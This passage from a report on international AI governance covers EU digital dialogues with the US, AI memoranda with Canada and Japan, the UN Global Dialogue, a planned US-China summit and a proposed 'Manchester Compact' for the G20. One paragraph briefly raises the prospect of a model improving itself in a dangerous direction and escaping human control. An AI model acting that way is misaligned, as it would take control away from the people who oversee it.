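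Progress on regular talks has been slow. In April 2026, the Commission said it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington to follow the Trade and Technology Council. In July, the delegation was still working out how often to hold the dialogue and at what level.

### Agreements with Canada and Japan

The EU has found it easier to sign AI agreements with other allies. On 7 December 2025, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI, according to *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The meeting also covered supercomputers and "AI factories", the EU's publicly funded computing centres for AI developers. The EU also has an AI memorandum with Japan, and works with Japan, South Korea and Singapore through similar digital partnerships.

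These agreements give European researchers and officials more partners, and carry less political risk because neither Canada nor Japan is campaigning against the AI Act. However, they can do little about the EU's main dependence, which is on American models. Canada and Japan can share computing facilities and research, but they cannot restore access to an American model.

### Agreement beyond allies

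Governments that distrust each other have so far agreed most readily on texts that require little of them. In February 2026, the US, the UK and China endorsed the New Delhi AI summit's voluntary declaration, which dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits. In the US Department of Commerce's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, G20 ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, likewise agreed to promote innovation, investment and research.

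The United Nations has had more trouble winning US support. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. A month later, an American official told the UN that the US rejected international efforts to assert "centralized control" over AI. The dialogue includes countries outside the main alliances, but it has no power over developers. Without American support, it can have little influence on the most important AI companies.

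Talks between the US and China are a harder test because these two countries build the most capable models. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected very little from Trump and Xi Jinping's summit planned for September 2026 in Washington. Kevin Allison thought the best likely outcome was a working group, a hotline or a framework for later talks, because the two governments mean different things by risk and Beijing's main concern is protecting the Communist Party. Emily Otto was more hopeful about cooperation to prevent a loss of control over AI. Neither government wants a system it cannot control, so both would have a reason to stop a model that was improving itself in a dangerous direction, but each would want to know that the other had stopped too.

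On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek the agreement. The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the supply-chain declarations, it would deal directly with safety, and the G20 includes China as well as the US and the EU.

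Those governments could probably all endorse human control in principle. Agreeing on independent checks would be harder, because China would have to accept scrutiny of its developers and the US would have to go beyond an accord under which companies seem to choose their own evaluators. Incident disclosure may be the most realistic part, since the EU and California already require it and reporting an incident reveals less than giving access to a model. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so UK developers may not face new legal duties until the G20 has finished negotiating.
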